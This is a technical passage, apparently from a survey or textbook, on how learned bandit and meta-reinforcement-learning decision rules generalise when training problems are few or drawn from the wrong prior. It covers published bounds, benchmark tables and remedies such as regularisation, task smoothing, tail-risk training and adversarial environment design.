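### Whether decisions have the same threshold

In regression, the threshold is the number of training problems below which extra data from the same list pushes the network towards the memoriser, and above which it pushes the network towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues could detect this because both reference answers have formulas. The Banyan, robot and language-model studies have no such reference rules and measure only success or reward, so they do not test for a threshold of this kind.

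Some results resemble a change from memorising to a general method, but don't establish one. With few training tasks, the robots got worse on new objects, and with more tasks they got better. The number of tasks needed for improvement depends on how good the original policy was, however, and doesn't show whether the robots were memorising. In *Agent-World*, scores rose markedly between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, but higher scores don't show whether the method changed either.

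The gambler's two-machine game would allow a direct test. Calculating backwards from the last coin gives the Bayes-optimal rule for the uniform prior, and the same calculation with a finite list of machine pairs gives the best memorising rule. Researchers could train networks on lists of different lengths and measure which of the two rules each network resembles as training continues. The results might differ from those for regression, because a gambler whose rule misidentifies the game stops trying the other machine and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

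Until someone measures such a threshold for decisions, the figures from regression are a poor guide to how many training problems a decision rule needs. Even in regression, the threshold depended on the size of the network.

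## When the real problems do not follow the assumed distribution

Suppose a designer wrongly believes that in every two-machine game one machine pays 95% of the time and the other 5%. The search over the fifty rules that try each machine m times and then commit will return m = 2, just as it did for the unlucky sample of five such games. Here, though, more training problems would not help, because even a million drawn from the assumed distribution would lead to the same choice. If the real rates are uniformly distributed, m = 2 earns 1.9 fewer coins per game than m = 6.

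Sampling more problems takes luck out of the search. It brings the chosen rule closer to the best one for the assumed prior, which here means the best rule for the wrong problems. To see how much this can cost, write J_D(x) for the expected regret of rule x under the assumed prior D, and J_U(x) for its expected regret under U, the distribution met in use. Let r be the best candidate under D and c the best under U. Then

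J_U(r) − J_U(c) = [J_U(r) − J_D(r)] + [J_D(r) − J_D(c)] + [J_D(c) − J_U(c)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because r is the best candidate under D. Each outer bracket compares one rule's regret under the two distributions, and neither contains the number of training problems.

The *total-variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of problems. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a game has H plays and each play can lose at most B coins, switching from one distribution to the other changes a rule's average regret by at most H·B·TV. The loss from searching under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2·H·B·TV. With 100 plays, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, this bound is 2 coins.

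The actual loss is often far smaller than the limit. In the two-coin game with one known machine, assuming a Beta(2,2) prior when the truth is Beta(1,1) loses 0.008 coins. The distance between these priors is 0.19, which gives a limit of 0.77 coins. The limit may not be this loose in every case, so it helps to check how real learned rules performed.

### Games longer or shorter than in training

Maes and colleagues tested each of their bandit rules at all three horizons, including the two it was not trained for. The table gives the average regret on win-or-lose machines with uniform rates.

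| Rule | Plays in training | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weights | 10 | 0.72 | 2.29 | 14.0 |
| 16 weights | 100 | 0.77 | 1.84 | 5.64 |
| 16 weights | 1,000 | 0.88 | 2.09 | 4.04 |
| Best formula | 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 14.7 |
| Best formula | 100 | 0.76 | 1.85 | 8.46 |
| Best formula | 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 4.16 |
| UCB1, tuned constant | 10 | 0.74 | 2.05 | 4.85 |
| UCB1, tuned constant | 100 | 0.74 | 2.05 | 4.84 |
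| UCB1, tuned constant | 1,000 | 0.74 | 2.08 | 4.91 |
| UCB1-Tuned | none | 0.75 | 2.28 | 5.43 |

In games of 1,000 plays, the 16-weight rule trained on games of ten plays loses 14.0 coins. A 16-weight rule trained on games of 1,000 plays loses 4.04, and UCB1-Tuned, which needs no training, loses 5.43. Using more weights did not help, since the 81-weight rule trained on games of ten plays loses 15.7.

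Training on ten-play games doesn't test what a rule does after the tenth play. Many sets of weights behave alike in the first ten plays but very differently once one machine has been played 500 times, and the training score doesn't reflect that difference. The 100-play formula can also permanently stop choosing the better machine, which loses more reward the longer the game lasts.

For UCB1, by contrast, the search chose a constant between 0.170 and 0.187 at every horizon, so the three tuned versions are almost the same rule. At 1,000 plays, the version tuned on ten-play games does slightly better than the one tuned on 1,000-play games, probably because each search used only 100 training problems. Theorists put the growing term ln t into the formula to cope with long games, and it still does so when the constant is tuned only on short ones. At 1,000 plays, using 16 weights instead of tuned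 UCB1 gains 0.87 coins if both were trained for that horizon, but loses about nine coins if both were trained on ten-play games.

Maes and colleagues write that rules trained on long games also work well on short ones. The results support this only loosely. At ten plays, the 16-weight rule trained on 1,000 plays has 22% more regret than the one trained on ten, and does worse than UCB1-Tuned. The second-best formula for 1,000 plays loses 1.10 coins at ten plays, slightly more than UCB1 with its textbook constant. These differences are fractions of a coin, and overestimating the horizon was much less harmful than underestimating it.

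### Pay-outs of a different kind

All the tuning and training used win-or-lose machines, but the rules were also tested on machines that pay any amount between 0 and 1. For each of these machines, the computer drew the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve uniformly between 0 and 1. It drew each pay-out from that curve, redrawing any value outside the range 0 to 1.

| Rule, trained for the horizon tested | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays |
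|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1-Tuned (no training) | 1.09 | 6.62 | 37.0 |
| UCB1, tuned constant | 1.05 | 6.06 | 33.0 |
| UCB-V, tuned constants | 1.01 | 5.30 | 27.5 |
| 16 weights | 0.97 | 5.13 | 28.2 |
| 81 weights | 0.97 | 5.03 | 27.3 |
| Best formula | 0.96 | 5.07 | 26.4 |

(UCB-V is an older rule whose bonus depends on how much a machine's pay-outs have varied so far.)

According to the paper, the learned rules generalise well most of the time and still outperform all the generic ones. In the table, this is true for games of 10 and 100 plays. At 1,000 plays, the formula still outperforms the generic rules, but tuned UCB-V beats the 16-weight rule and practically matches the 81-weight rule. The version of UCB-V tuned on ten-play games does better still, losing 26.8 coins, and beats both. The learned rules trained on 100-play games lose between 27.7 and 29.8 coins at this length, and all do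 worse than every tuned version of UCB-V.

The learned rules lost most of their advantage in long games, though their performance did not collapse. On win-or-lose machines, the 81-weight rule's regret at 1,000 plays was 23% lower than UCB-V's, but on the new machines it was less than 1% lower. A win-or-lose machine's pay-out rate determines its variance, so measuring the variance separately, as UCB-V does, adds little. On the new machines the noise varies independently of the mean, which probably explains why UCB-V ranked higher there.

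The ranking of the rules in this test is safer to use than the regret figures. Cutting off a bell curve at 0 and 1 pulls its average towards one half. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the average pay-out is only 0.53. For problems drawn as the paper describes, the average pay-outs of the two machines typically differ by about 0.15, so choosing at random would lose roughly 0.75 coins in ten plays. Every rule in the table lost more than that, so the test problems or the regret calculation probably differed from the description.

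### A correct prior and a uniform one

A change of horizon or pay-out type is a specific error. In their 2015 benchmark, Castronovo and colleagues tested a more general one, where the designer knows almost nothing about how actions change the state. They drew Markov decision processes from a test distribution and gave each method either that same distribution or a uniform one as its prior. Using the uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen every action in every state lead once to each state.

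The benchmark has three families of problems. In the chain, five states are in a row with the best rewards at the end, and each of three actions leads either one state forward or back to the start. In the grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five board from one corner to the opposite one. Each of four actions either moves it one cell in the chosen direction or fails and leaves it in place, with unknown probabilities. The third family consists of two loops, one with higher rewards than the other.

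| Method | Chain, correct prior | Chain, uniform prior | Grid, correct prior | Grid, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPS | 42.47 | 39.29 | 7.03 | 1.09 |
| BEB | 41.72 | 38.34 | 6.76 | 0.29 |
| ε-greedy | 40.62 | 37.69 | 6.90 | 0.63 |
| BAMCP | 35.56 | 33.87 | 6.43 | 0.51 |
| SBOSS | 35.90 | 38.77 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| Random actions | 31.12 | 31.67 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

(Average discounted rewards, higher is better. BEB adds a bonus for rarely seen moves, and SBOSS plans with several processes sampled from the posterior.)

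OPPS, the search over short formulas, has the highest average in all four columns. On the double loop with the correct prior, BAMCP scores 3.11 to OPPS's 3.10, which is effectively a tie. These rankings don't measure how much a wrong prior lowers a method's score. With a wrong prior, OPPS keeps 67% of its advantage over random actions on the chain, but only 13% on the grid.

Castronovo and colleagues don't explain this difference, but their definitions of the problems suggest two reasons. First, the uniform prior contains more wrong information for the data to correct on the grid than on the chain. It starts with one imaginary observation for each state, which means five for every action on the chain and 25 on the grid. If an action always succeeds, an agent with the uniform prior needs four successes on the chain before it considers success more likely than not, and 24 on the grid. The correct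 prior allows only two outcomes, so one success is enough. Second, the chain has only 15 combinations of state and action to learn, compared with 96 on the grid.

The other reason is that the grid gives a reward only on arrival at the far corner, at least eight moves from the start. An agent with a poor model of the board rarely gets there, so it earns almost nothing and sees few examples of what leads to the reward. On the chain, returning to the start is a second sensible strategy, and even random actions earn almost three quarters of the best score. The search in OPPS also went wrong, because it chose its formula on simulated boards where any action could lead to any cell.

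The benchmark paper prints its 95% confidence interval as the mean ± 2σ/N, where N is the number of test problems, but this is very likely a misprint. The standard error of a mean is σ/√N, so the interval should be the mean ± 2σ/√N. The paper's significance test uses the square root, and the published widths make sense only with it. If N were 500, for instance, the half-width of 1.91 for OPPS on the chain would imply a standard deviation of 478 under the printed formula, eleven times the average score, but a plausible 21 under the usual one.

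With the square root included, the loss of 3.2 points on the chain is about 2.5 standard errors, and the loss on the grid is clear. First place on the chain is less certain, because with the uniform prior the paper's test cannot distinguish OPPS from BEB, SBOSS and ε-greedy. Each score also comes from the best of many settings (40 for OPPS), chosen on the test problems themselves, which makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

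### A limit for Thompson sampling

The limit of 2·H·B·TV covers a rule that is the best candidate under the assumed prior. Thompson sampling is not the best rule even for its own prior, so it needs a separate argument. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that using the wrong prior changes its expected total reward by at most

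2·H²·B·TV,

where B is now the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions in the same problem. The proof has four steps:

1. At each play, a Thompson sampler draws one problem from its posterior and takes the action that is best there. Two samplers with different priors can therefore be coupled so that they disagree with a probability no greater than the distance between their posteriors.
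2. After some histories the two posteriors differ greatly, but such histories are rare. Averaged over the histories that occur, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors.
3. Adding this up over H plays, the samplers act differently somewhere in the game with a probability of at most 2·H·TV.
4. A game in which they differ costs at most H·B.

Suppose B = 1 and the distance is 0.01. With 10 plays, the limit is 2 units of reward out of a possible 10. With 100 plays, it is 200 units, twice the largest possible loss, so it gives no information. For this distance, the theorem stops being useful at 50 plays.

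The limit holds for any pair of priors and any number of actions, and it extends to contextual bandits and to problems with hidden states. It also covers rules that draw n problems from the posterior before each action, with the limit multiplied by n. The rule must depend on the posterior in some stable way like this, because a rule that always plays a certain machine whenever the prior gives that machine any chance of being best can change completely after a tiny change in the prior.

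Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. When there are many more actions than plays and the distance between the priors is much smaller than 1/H, Thompson sampling loses about H²·TV/2 for some pairs of priors with rewards between 0 and 1, a quarter of the upper limit. For H = 100 and a distance of 0.001, the upper limit is 20 units and the loss for such a pair is about 5.

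The same loss would result if the sampler had probability TV, at every play, of making a mistake it never recovers from. It would have made such a mistake by play h with probability about h·TV, and summing this over H plays gives about H²·TV/2. The theorem only proves that bad pairs of priors exist, so the loss in an ordinary two-machine game may be far smaller.

### Why data may not overwhelm the prior

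A wrong prior can do harm when there is too little data to correct it. Bayesians often argue that the harm does not last, because the data eventually outweigh the prior as long as it gives the true problem some probability, however small. Simchowitz and colleagues call this condition a "grain of truth" and accept the argument for very long horizons. Their counterexample for short horizons is a news site that can recommend only a few articles to a new visitor before the visitor leaves.

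A wrong prior can distort an estimate when there is little data. Suppose a machine pays out 80% of the time, but the designer's prior is Beta(50,50), which is concentrated around one half. After eight wins in ten plays, the estimate is only 53%. After 800 wins in 1,000 plays, it is 77%.

The wrong prior does more harm if the gambler also has a machine known to pay 55% of the time. Even ten wins in a row would raise the estimate for the unknown machine only to 54.5%, so in a ten-play game the Bayes-optimal rule for this prior never plays the unknown machine. The wrong prior prevents the gambler from collecting the data that would correct it, and costs 2.5 coins out of an expected 8.

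Learned rules need not recover in long games either, as the 16-weight rule trained on ten plays shows.

If the same kind of problem keeps recurring, a designer can estimate the prior from past ones. For win-or-lose machines with Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of past problems needed to estimate the prior to within a distance of ε grows like K²·ln K/ε², where K is the number of machines. The designer needs at least two plays of the same machine within a problem, because one play per problem is enough to estimate the average win rate across problems but not how much the rate varies. Under the theorem for Thompson sampling, keeping the guaranteed loss constant requires the distance to shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon takes 16 times as many past problems.

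In a simulation with six machines and ten plays per problem, the true prior linked the machines in two groups of three, so a good result on one machine was evidence about the other two in its group. A learner that estimated only the machines' average rewards soon did better than a fixed wrong prior, but then levelled off well below Thompson sampling with the true prior. A learner that also estimated how the machines vary together performed nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior after 5,000 exploratory problems, not counting the reward lost by exploring.

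### Bounds for learned agents under shift

Many learned agents don't use an explicit posterior, so the theorem for Thompson sampling doesn't cover them. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between an agent's average return on its training problems and its expected return on problems from another distribution. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution.) For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

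L·√(2D) + L·√(2I/N) + L·√(2A).

L = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the distribution in use, and N is the number of training problems. The term I measures how much information the learned parameters contain about the particular training problems. The term A measures how much information an adapted policy contains, on average, about the problem it was adapted to.

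Training on more problems shrinks only the middle term. The mismatch term stays the same, consistent with the telescoping argument. The term for adaptation within a problem also stays the same, and Liu says it remains even when the distributions are identical.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. Once D exceeds ½, the mismatch term alone is larger than the highest possible return, and a sampler that covers a random half of the real problems evenly and misses the rest has D = 0.69. D is infinite if the sampler can produce problems that never occur in use, although practising on a few irrelevant problems may do little harm. Liu therefore separately analyses training on a broad set of problems and using the agent on part of it. In that setting, adding problems unrelated to the target brings limited benefit, and can even make the bound worse if the number of related problems doesn't grow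 too.

More usefully, D is at most the divergence between the starting states plus, for each step, the largest divergence in the movements and rewards. This decomposition shows which part of the sampler is responsible for the mismatch, whereas total variation treats a problem as a single unit. For a robot, an error in the floor's friction affects the movements at every step, so it can count many times, while an error in the starting position counts once.

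### Rare disasters and the wrong noise

A rule can also fail because its designer misjudged the noise within each problem. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies rules, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, that are designed to have the smallest possible expected regret in long games. Their expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays T.

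Although the average regret is low, very large losses can still occur on rare occasions. For many continuous pay-outs, including normal distributions with a known variance, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed fraction of T. Regret proportional to T therefore has a probability of about 1/T. This falls too slowly to ignore in a long game, as one could if it fell exponentially with T.

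Most of these disasters begin with an unlucky run on the best machine. An optimised rule plays an apparently bad machine only about ln T times, so an unlucky run of that length is enough to make the rule neglect the best machine for most of the game. The probability of such a run is exponential in ln T, and therefore a power of T. An inferior machine would need good luck on a large share of its plays to cause the same loss, which is far less likely.

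Win-or-lose machines are somewhat safer. Fan and Glynn's formula gives a probability of about x^(−1.79) for win rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The exponent approaches −1 as the rates get closer, and is −1.03 for rates of 0.60 and 0.59.

In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis beyond these simple families of pay-outs. They prove that, for a generalised version of KL-UCB, the probability of a regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. This holds for any pay-outs within a known range, and for some that can occasionally be extremely large. If the pay-outs can take only a known, finite set of values, they find the exact exponent. For the broader classes, a gap remains between the guaranteed exponent and the best known lower bound, so the true risk may be smaller.

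Because the exponent is −1, even a slight underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow faster than ln T. Suppose KL-UCB assumes bell-curve pay-outs with variance v, but the true variance is w. The exponent becomes −v/w, and if w is larger than v, expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(1 − v/w). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is the square root of T, which is 100 after 10,000 plays, while ln T is about 9.

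Fan and Glynn stress that even the slightest understatement of the variance makes regret grow as a power of the number of plays, T, instead of logarithmically. This is true in the limit, but the difference can take a very long time to appear. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, regret grows like T^0.09, which, ignoring constants, overtakes ln T only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ plays. In games of realistic length, a small error in the variance therefore matters much less than the theorem might suggest, though a large one still matters a great deal.

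Dependence between pay-outs has a similar effect. For two win-or-lose machines with long-run rates of 0.8 and 0.7, the exponent is −1.34 if the plays are independent. If the better machine instead has streaks, paying with probability 0.85 after a win and 0.6 after a loss, the exponent becomes −0.76 and expected regret grows at least roughly like T^0.24. The better machine's long-run rate is still 0.8, so a designer who checked only the average pay-out would not notice the error.

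The search by Maes and colleagues pushed UCB1 in this direction. For bell-curve pay-outs, the constant C in its bonus corresponds to an assumed variance of C/2. The tuned value of 0.17 therefore corresponds to a variance of 0.085, about a third of the 0.25 variance of a win-or-lose machine that pays half the time. If bell-curve pay-outs had a variance of 0.25, regret would eventually grow like T^0.66. Over 1,000 plays on the training distribution, though, the tuned rule still does far better than the textbook version.

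Fan and Glynn restore the margin by widening the confidence intervals of KL-UCB so that it explores 1 + b times as much. The exponent is then −(1 + b) or lower, and expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. However, expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b in the limit, so protecting against a doubled variance doubles the regret even when the assumed variance is correct. Fan and Glynn also prove that no rule can get an exponent of −(1 + b) on every problem in the family with a smaller increase in expected regret.

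## Ways to make the learned rule generalise better

Wider confidence intervals make KL-UCB more robust when the designer has underestimated the noise, but they raise regret when the estimate was right. Most remedies have a similar drawback, so it helps to find out why a rule generalises poorly before choosing one. If the rule does much worse on new problems drawn from the training prior than on its training problems, the sample was too small. A rule that does well on both but badly in use was trained on the wrong prior.

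### New problems at every step

When a simulator exists, the search can draw new training problems in every round instead of reusing the same ones, so there is no fixed list to memorise. The formula search OPPS did this at each of its million steps.

The cross-entropy search for bandit rules returned the candidate with the lowest regret seen in any round. If the problems changed every round, that candidate could be a mediocre rule that happened to be tested on an easy sample. Scoring the last few candidates again on a larger set of new problems avoids this. Within a round, all candidates should still be tested on the same problems.

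Generating more training problems takes almost no effort in a bandit simulator, but it isn't an option when the problems come from past records or when people have to build each one.

### Restraining the search

When the list of problems is fixed, the simplest way to limit overfitting is to choose from a smaller set of candidate rules, such as the index rules, which cannot be tailored to individual machines. However, the best rule may lie outside that set.

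A designer can also keep a large set of candidate rules and regularise the search by penalising some of them. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) begins with an example of what can go wrong without regularisation. Each problem hides a binary code of T digits. At every step the state very probably reveals the next digit. Only the last action is scored, and its score depends on the code. There are 2^T codes, or about a million when T is 20. If they are equally likely, a sample of a million problems misses about 37% of them. On a missing code, the rule with the best training score has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong last action. So if the candidate set contains every possible rule, the number of training problems needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

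One remedy adds a penalty at every step, equal to λ times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, the length is 1 if the rule always takes the same action and 0.71 if it chooses each with equal probability, so the penalty favours rules that spread probability across actions. It also makes the learned rule *stable*, meaning that removing one of the N training problems and searching again gives nearly the same rule. The rule therefore cannot have memorised any single training problem.

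For a finite number of possible problems, the theorem limits how much more the chosen rule costs than the Bayes-optimal one. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, there are A actions, and the rarest problem has probability p. Ignoring a term that vanishes exponentially fast, the limit is

2λT + √( T²/(2Nδ) + 24·A·T³/(δλNp) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the price of hedging, and the second is the risk from the finite sample. A larger λ raises one and lowers the other. If λ shrinks like N^(−1/3), the whole limit does too.

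This numerical guarantee is weak. Tamar and colleagues illustrate it with λ = 1, which makes the first term 2T for costs between 0 and 1, twice the most that any rule can lose. With infinitely many possible problems, they also have to assume that any history possible in one problem is possible in all the others, and the limit can again grow exponentially with the horizon. The theorems concern the exact optimum of the penalised score, which nobody can compute for long horizons, but they do explain why a penalty can help and how much bias it may add. In practice, stopping training early or distilling a network into a fresh copy may restrain the network in a similar way.

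### Smoothing the list of training problems

Instead of penalising the rule, a designer can estimate the distribution that the training problems came from and generate new ones. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, do this with *kernel density estimation*. Each problem is a point x with d coordinates, such as the two pay-out rates of a bandit. The estimate places a small bell curve on each of the n training problems:

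f̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ K_h(x − xᵢ).

K_h is a bell curve whose standard deviation in every direction is h, the bandwidth. To draw from the estimate f̂, the computer picks a training problem at random and adds noise drawn from K_h to its coordinates. The search then uses f̂ as the prior.

If h is too small, the estimate is little more than the original list. If it is too large, the estimate blurs real features of the prior. Let f be the true density, and suppose that it never changes by more than a constant times (distance)^α, with α at most 1. Leaving out constants, the largest error in the estimate is then at most

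h^α + √( ln n / (n·h^d) ).

The first term is the blurring, and the second is the noise from a finite sample. They balance when h is proportional to (ln n/n)^(1/(2α+d)), which makes both equal to (ln n/n)^(α/(2α+d)).

The rest of the proof resembles the argument about a wrong prior, with the estimate as the wrong prior. A rule that is optimal for f̂ loses at most 2·C·T times the total difference between f̂ and f, where C is the largest cost per step. If the possible problems fill a region of volume V, the total difference is at most V times the largest error. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the regret relative to the Bayes-optimal rule is therefore at most

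2·C·T·V·c·(ln n/n)^(α/(2α+d)),

where c depends on the number of coordinates and the smoothness of the prior.

Because of the exponent, tightening the bound takes many more training problems as the number of coordinates grows. With α = 1 and logarithms ignored, making the bound ten times smaller takes 10³ times as many training problems in one dimension, 10⁴ times as many in two and 10¹² times as many in ten. A decision process with five states, three actions and two possible rewards has 105 coordinates if nothing is known about its structure, so it would take 10¹⁰⁷ times as many. The smoothness assumption also excludes the gambler's uniform prior, whose density jumps at the edges.

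Real problems often vary in fewer dimensions than are used to describe them. In a standard test, an agent looks for a goal hidden on a half circle. The goal has two coordinates, but one angle determines both. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for problems that lie close to a flat surface of low dimension. The exponent in this bound contains the lower dimension, but the bound also has an additional error term that grows with the square of the horizon.

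Unlike the penalty that favours hedging, this method involves exponential growth in the number of coordinates rather than in the horizon. It therefore suits long games that differ in only a few ways.

If only M distinct problems are possible, no smoothing is needed, and the natural estimate is how often each problem occurred in the sample. This estimate is equivalent to the training list itself, so the analysis also covers ordinary training without any penalty. The resulting bound grows roughly like T·√(M/n), so ordinary training is safe once the sample is much larger than the number of possible problems. This agrees with the example of the binary codes, where M is 2^T.

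To test this in practice, the researchers modified VariBAD, a meta-learner with two networks. The first condenses the agent's history into a short list of numbers and learns to predict states and rewards from it, and the second chooses actions. The new version, VariBAD Dream, fits a smooth probability distribution to the lists obtained at the end of the training problems, draws new lists from it, and uses the first network to simulate the corresponding problems. The agent trains on these "dream environments" as well as the real ones.

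On the half circle, with 20 or 30 training problems, the dreams modestly raised the average return on 50 new problems, and the improvement appeared across 15 training runs. With ten training problems, the method failed with or without dreams, and with 40 it was already close to optimal without them. A rival method that averaged the lists of different problems did not help, perhaps because invented problems help only if they resemble ones that could occur, and the average of two points on a half circle lies inside it, where no goal ever is.

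### Learning the parts separately

The number of coordinates matters less if a problem consists of independent parts. Suppose a robot must find four hidden objects, one in each of four rooms, and each position is a single number. Estimating the joint distribution of all four positions is a four-dimensional task, so a tenfold improvement takes 10⁶ times as many training problems when α = 1. Estimating the distribution for each room separately takes only 10³ times as many.

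Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, prove the general result. For K independent parts with D coordinates each, the bound is proportional to

K·(ln N/N)^(α/(2α+D)),

so the number of parts multiplies the bound instead of entering the exponent. The designer has to know that the parts really are independent. If the object in one room gave a clue to the next, separate estimates would discard it.

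Their learner, MAMBA, doesn't estimate these distributions explicitly. It builds on Dreamer, a system that learns to predict what happens next and trains its policy on imagined continuations. Predicting one step ahead mostly involves the current room, whereas VariBAD tries to predict the whole game from every moment. The researchers tested the systems on rows of rooms that the agent had to solve in order:

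| Rooms | VariBAD | Dreamer | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 158.7 | 137.5 | 156.2 |
| 4 | 88.1 | 115.0 | 136.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 96.5 | 113.1 |
| 6 | −11.0 | 69.5 | 94.5 |

(Average total reward on 1,000 held-out problems, from four training runs.)

MAMBA and VariBAD differ in many ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of local prediction. A cleaner comparison changed only VariBAD's prediction window, to ten steps around the present, which improved its results with both four and five rooms. These tests vary the number of rooms, not the number of training problems, so they support the idea behind the theorem more than the bound itself. MAMBA has to process every game from its first step, which makes it slower to train than Dreamer.

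### Widening a doubtful prior

None of these methods corrects a prior that describes the wrong problems, but a designer who doubts the prior can spread it over a wider range of problems. For the designer who believed that one machine always pays 95% of the time and the other 5%, the search returned a trial of m = 2 plays per machine. If the designer instead splits the probability equally between that belief and the uniform prior, the best choice is m = 3. Compared with m = 2, this increases the loss from 2.4 to 2.8 coins if the original belief was right, but reduces it from 6.0 to 4.9 if the rates are really uniform.

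*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes the same issue for learned methods of numerical optimisation. It cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which learned methods failed on problems from a different distribution, while classical algorithms still worked. According to the paper, a broader training distribution improves generalisation. But the robots that practised on one object in many scenes showed that the training problems have to vary in the ways that matter when the rule is used.

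### Average, worst case and worst tail

A wider prior still needs probabilities, and the choice of rule can depend on them. Suppose rule A has a regret of 1 on common problems and 20 on rare ones, while rule B has 3 and 5. If 10% of problems are rare, A has the lower average regret, 2.9 against 3.2. If 20% are rare, B has the lower average, 3.4 against 4.8. The two tie when the share is 2/17, or about 11.8%. A designer who knows only that the share is between 10% and 20% cannot tell which rule has the lower average regret.

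Training for the worst case does not require knowing the share of rare problems. B's worst regret is 5 and A's is 20, so B is better by this criterion whatever the share. But if rare problems almost never occur, choosing B loses 2 units in nearly every game and gives very little protection.

The average over the worst tail, such as the worst tenth of problems, lies between these two objectives. In finance it is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

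| Share of rare problems | A, average | B, average | A, worst tenth | B, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 20 | 5 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 20 | 5 |

For these two rules, scoring the worst tenth has the same effect as making rare problems ten times as frequent, up to 100%. B becomes the better choice once rare problems make up more than 1.2% of all problems. The designer still has to choose the size of the tail, according to how much average performance they would give up for safety.

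Tail training takes more computation. To train on the worst tenth of problems, the computer has to run the rule on ten times as many as it uses. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these runs by using past results to train a small network that predicts the loss on a problem from its parameters, such as a robot's mass or target speed. The method then selects problems with a high predicted loss or an uncertain prediction. In a curve-fitting test, it added 14% to the running time, compared with 50% for a method that ran twice as many problems and kept the worse half.

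In simulated robot tasks, the worst-tenth return was over 20% higher than with average-case training on every benchmark. Keeping the worse half also improved tail performance in most cases, but lowered the average return on three benchmarks. The predictive method kept the average close to that of average-case training on two of those three. On image classification, tail training improved the average as well, so the trade-off between tail and average performance is common but not inevitable.

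Later papers report further gains. The method in *Fast and Robust* (2025) adds a preference for varied problems, and it beat rival methods on the worst tenth by more than 15% in all but one of the paper's robot benchmarks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) reports a worst-tenth return over 40% higher than average-case training on Lunar-Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. These percentages are hard to compare between tasks because the zero point of a game's score is arbitrary.

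Lunar-Lander, where the engine's strength varied from problem to problem, also shows how tail training can fail. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the method that kept the worse half had poor average returns and one of the two lowest results on the worst tenth, which it was meant to improve. They explain that selecting by difficulty does harm when it keeps selecting problems that no policy can solve.

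### An opponent who chooses the problems

The same objection applies to any search for low rewards. An adversary that designs mazes to minimise the agent's reward will wall in the goal. The agent then learns nothing, because every policy gets zero reward.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In a maze with no route to the goal, both are zero, so the adversary gains nothing. They match the competing objectives to older decision rules: uniform sampling to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case reward to Wald's maximin rule, and worst-case regret to Savage's minimax regret.

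Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each maze, which is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the one the designer wants, the protagonist:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls.
2. Both agents try the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average result.
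4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a high regret, and the protagonist for a low one.

If quick solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to get harder, which produces a curriculum. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises worst-case regret if the three reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist respond optimally as a team, though this kind of training may never reach one.

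Each of five trained agents made ten attempts at mazes designed by people. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents given worst-case training and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a second, harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. PAIRED agents still failed in most attempts, but their advantage over agents trained by the other two methods is large.

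Measuring regret steers the adversary away from unsolvable problems, but not from irrelevant ones. A maze that never occurs in use can have high regret, and practising on it may take time away from mazes that do occur. The designer therefore still has to decide which problems the adversary is allowed to build.

Regret also includes the loss that no rule can avoid while learning. In the game with 100 machines of which one always pays, even the best rule earns 49.5 fewer coins on average than a player who knows which machine that is. An adversary that maximises regret would keep choosing such games, even though the rule can't do better in them, and would ignore a two-machine game where the rule's regret is four coins but could be two.

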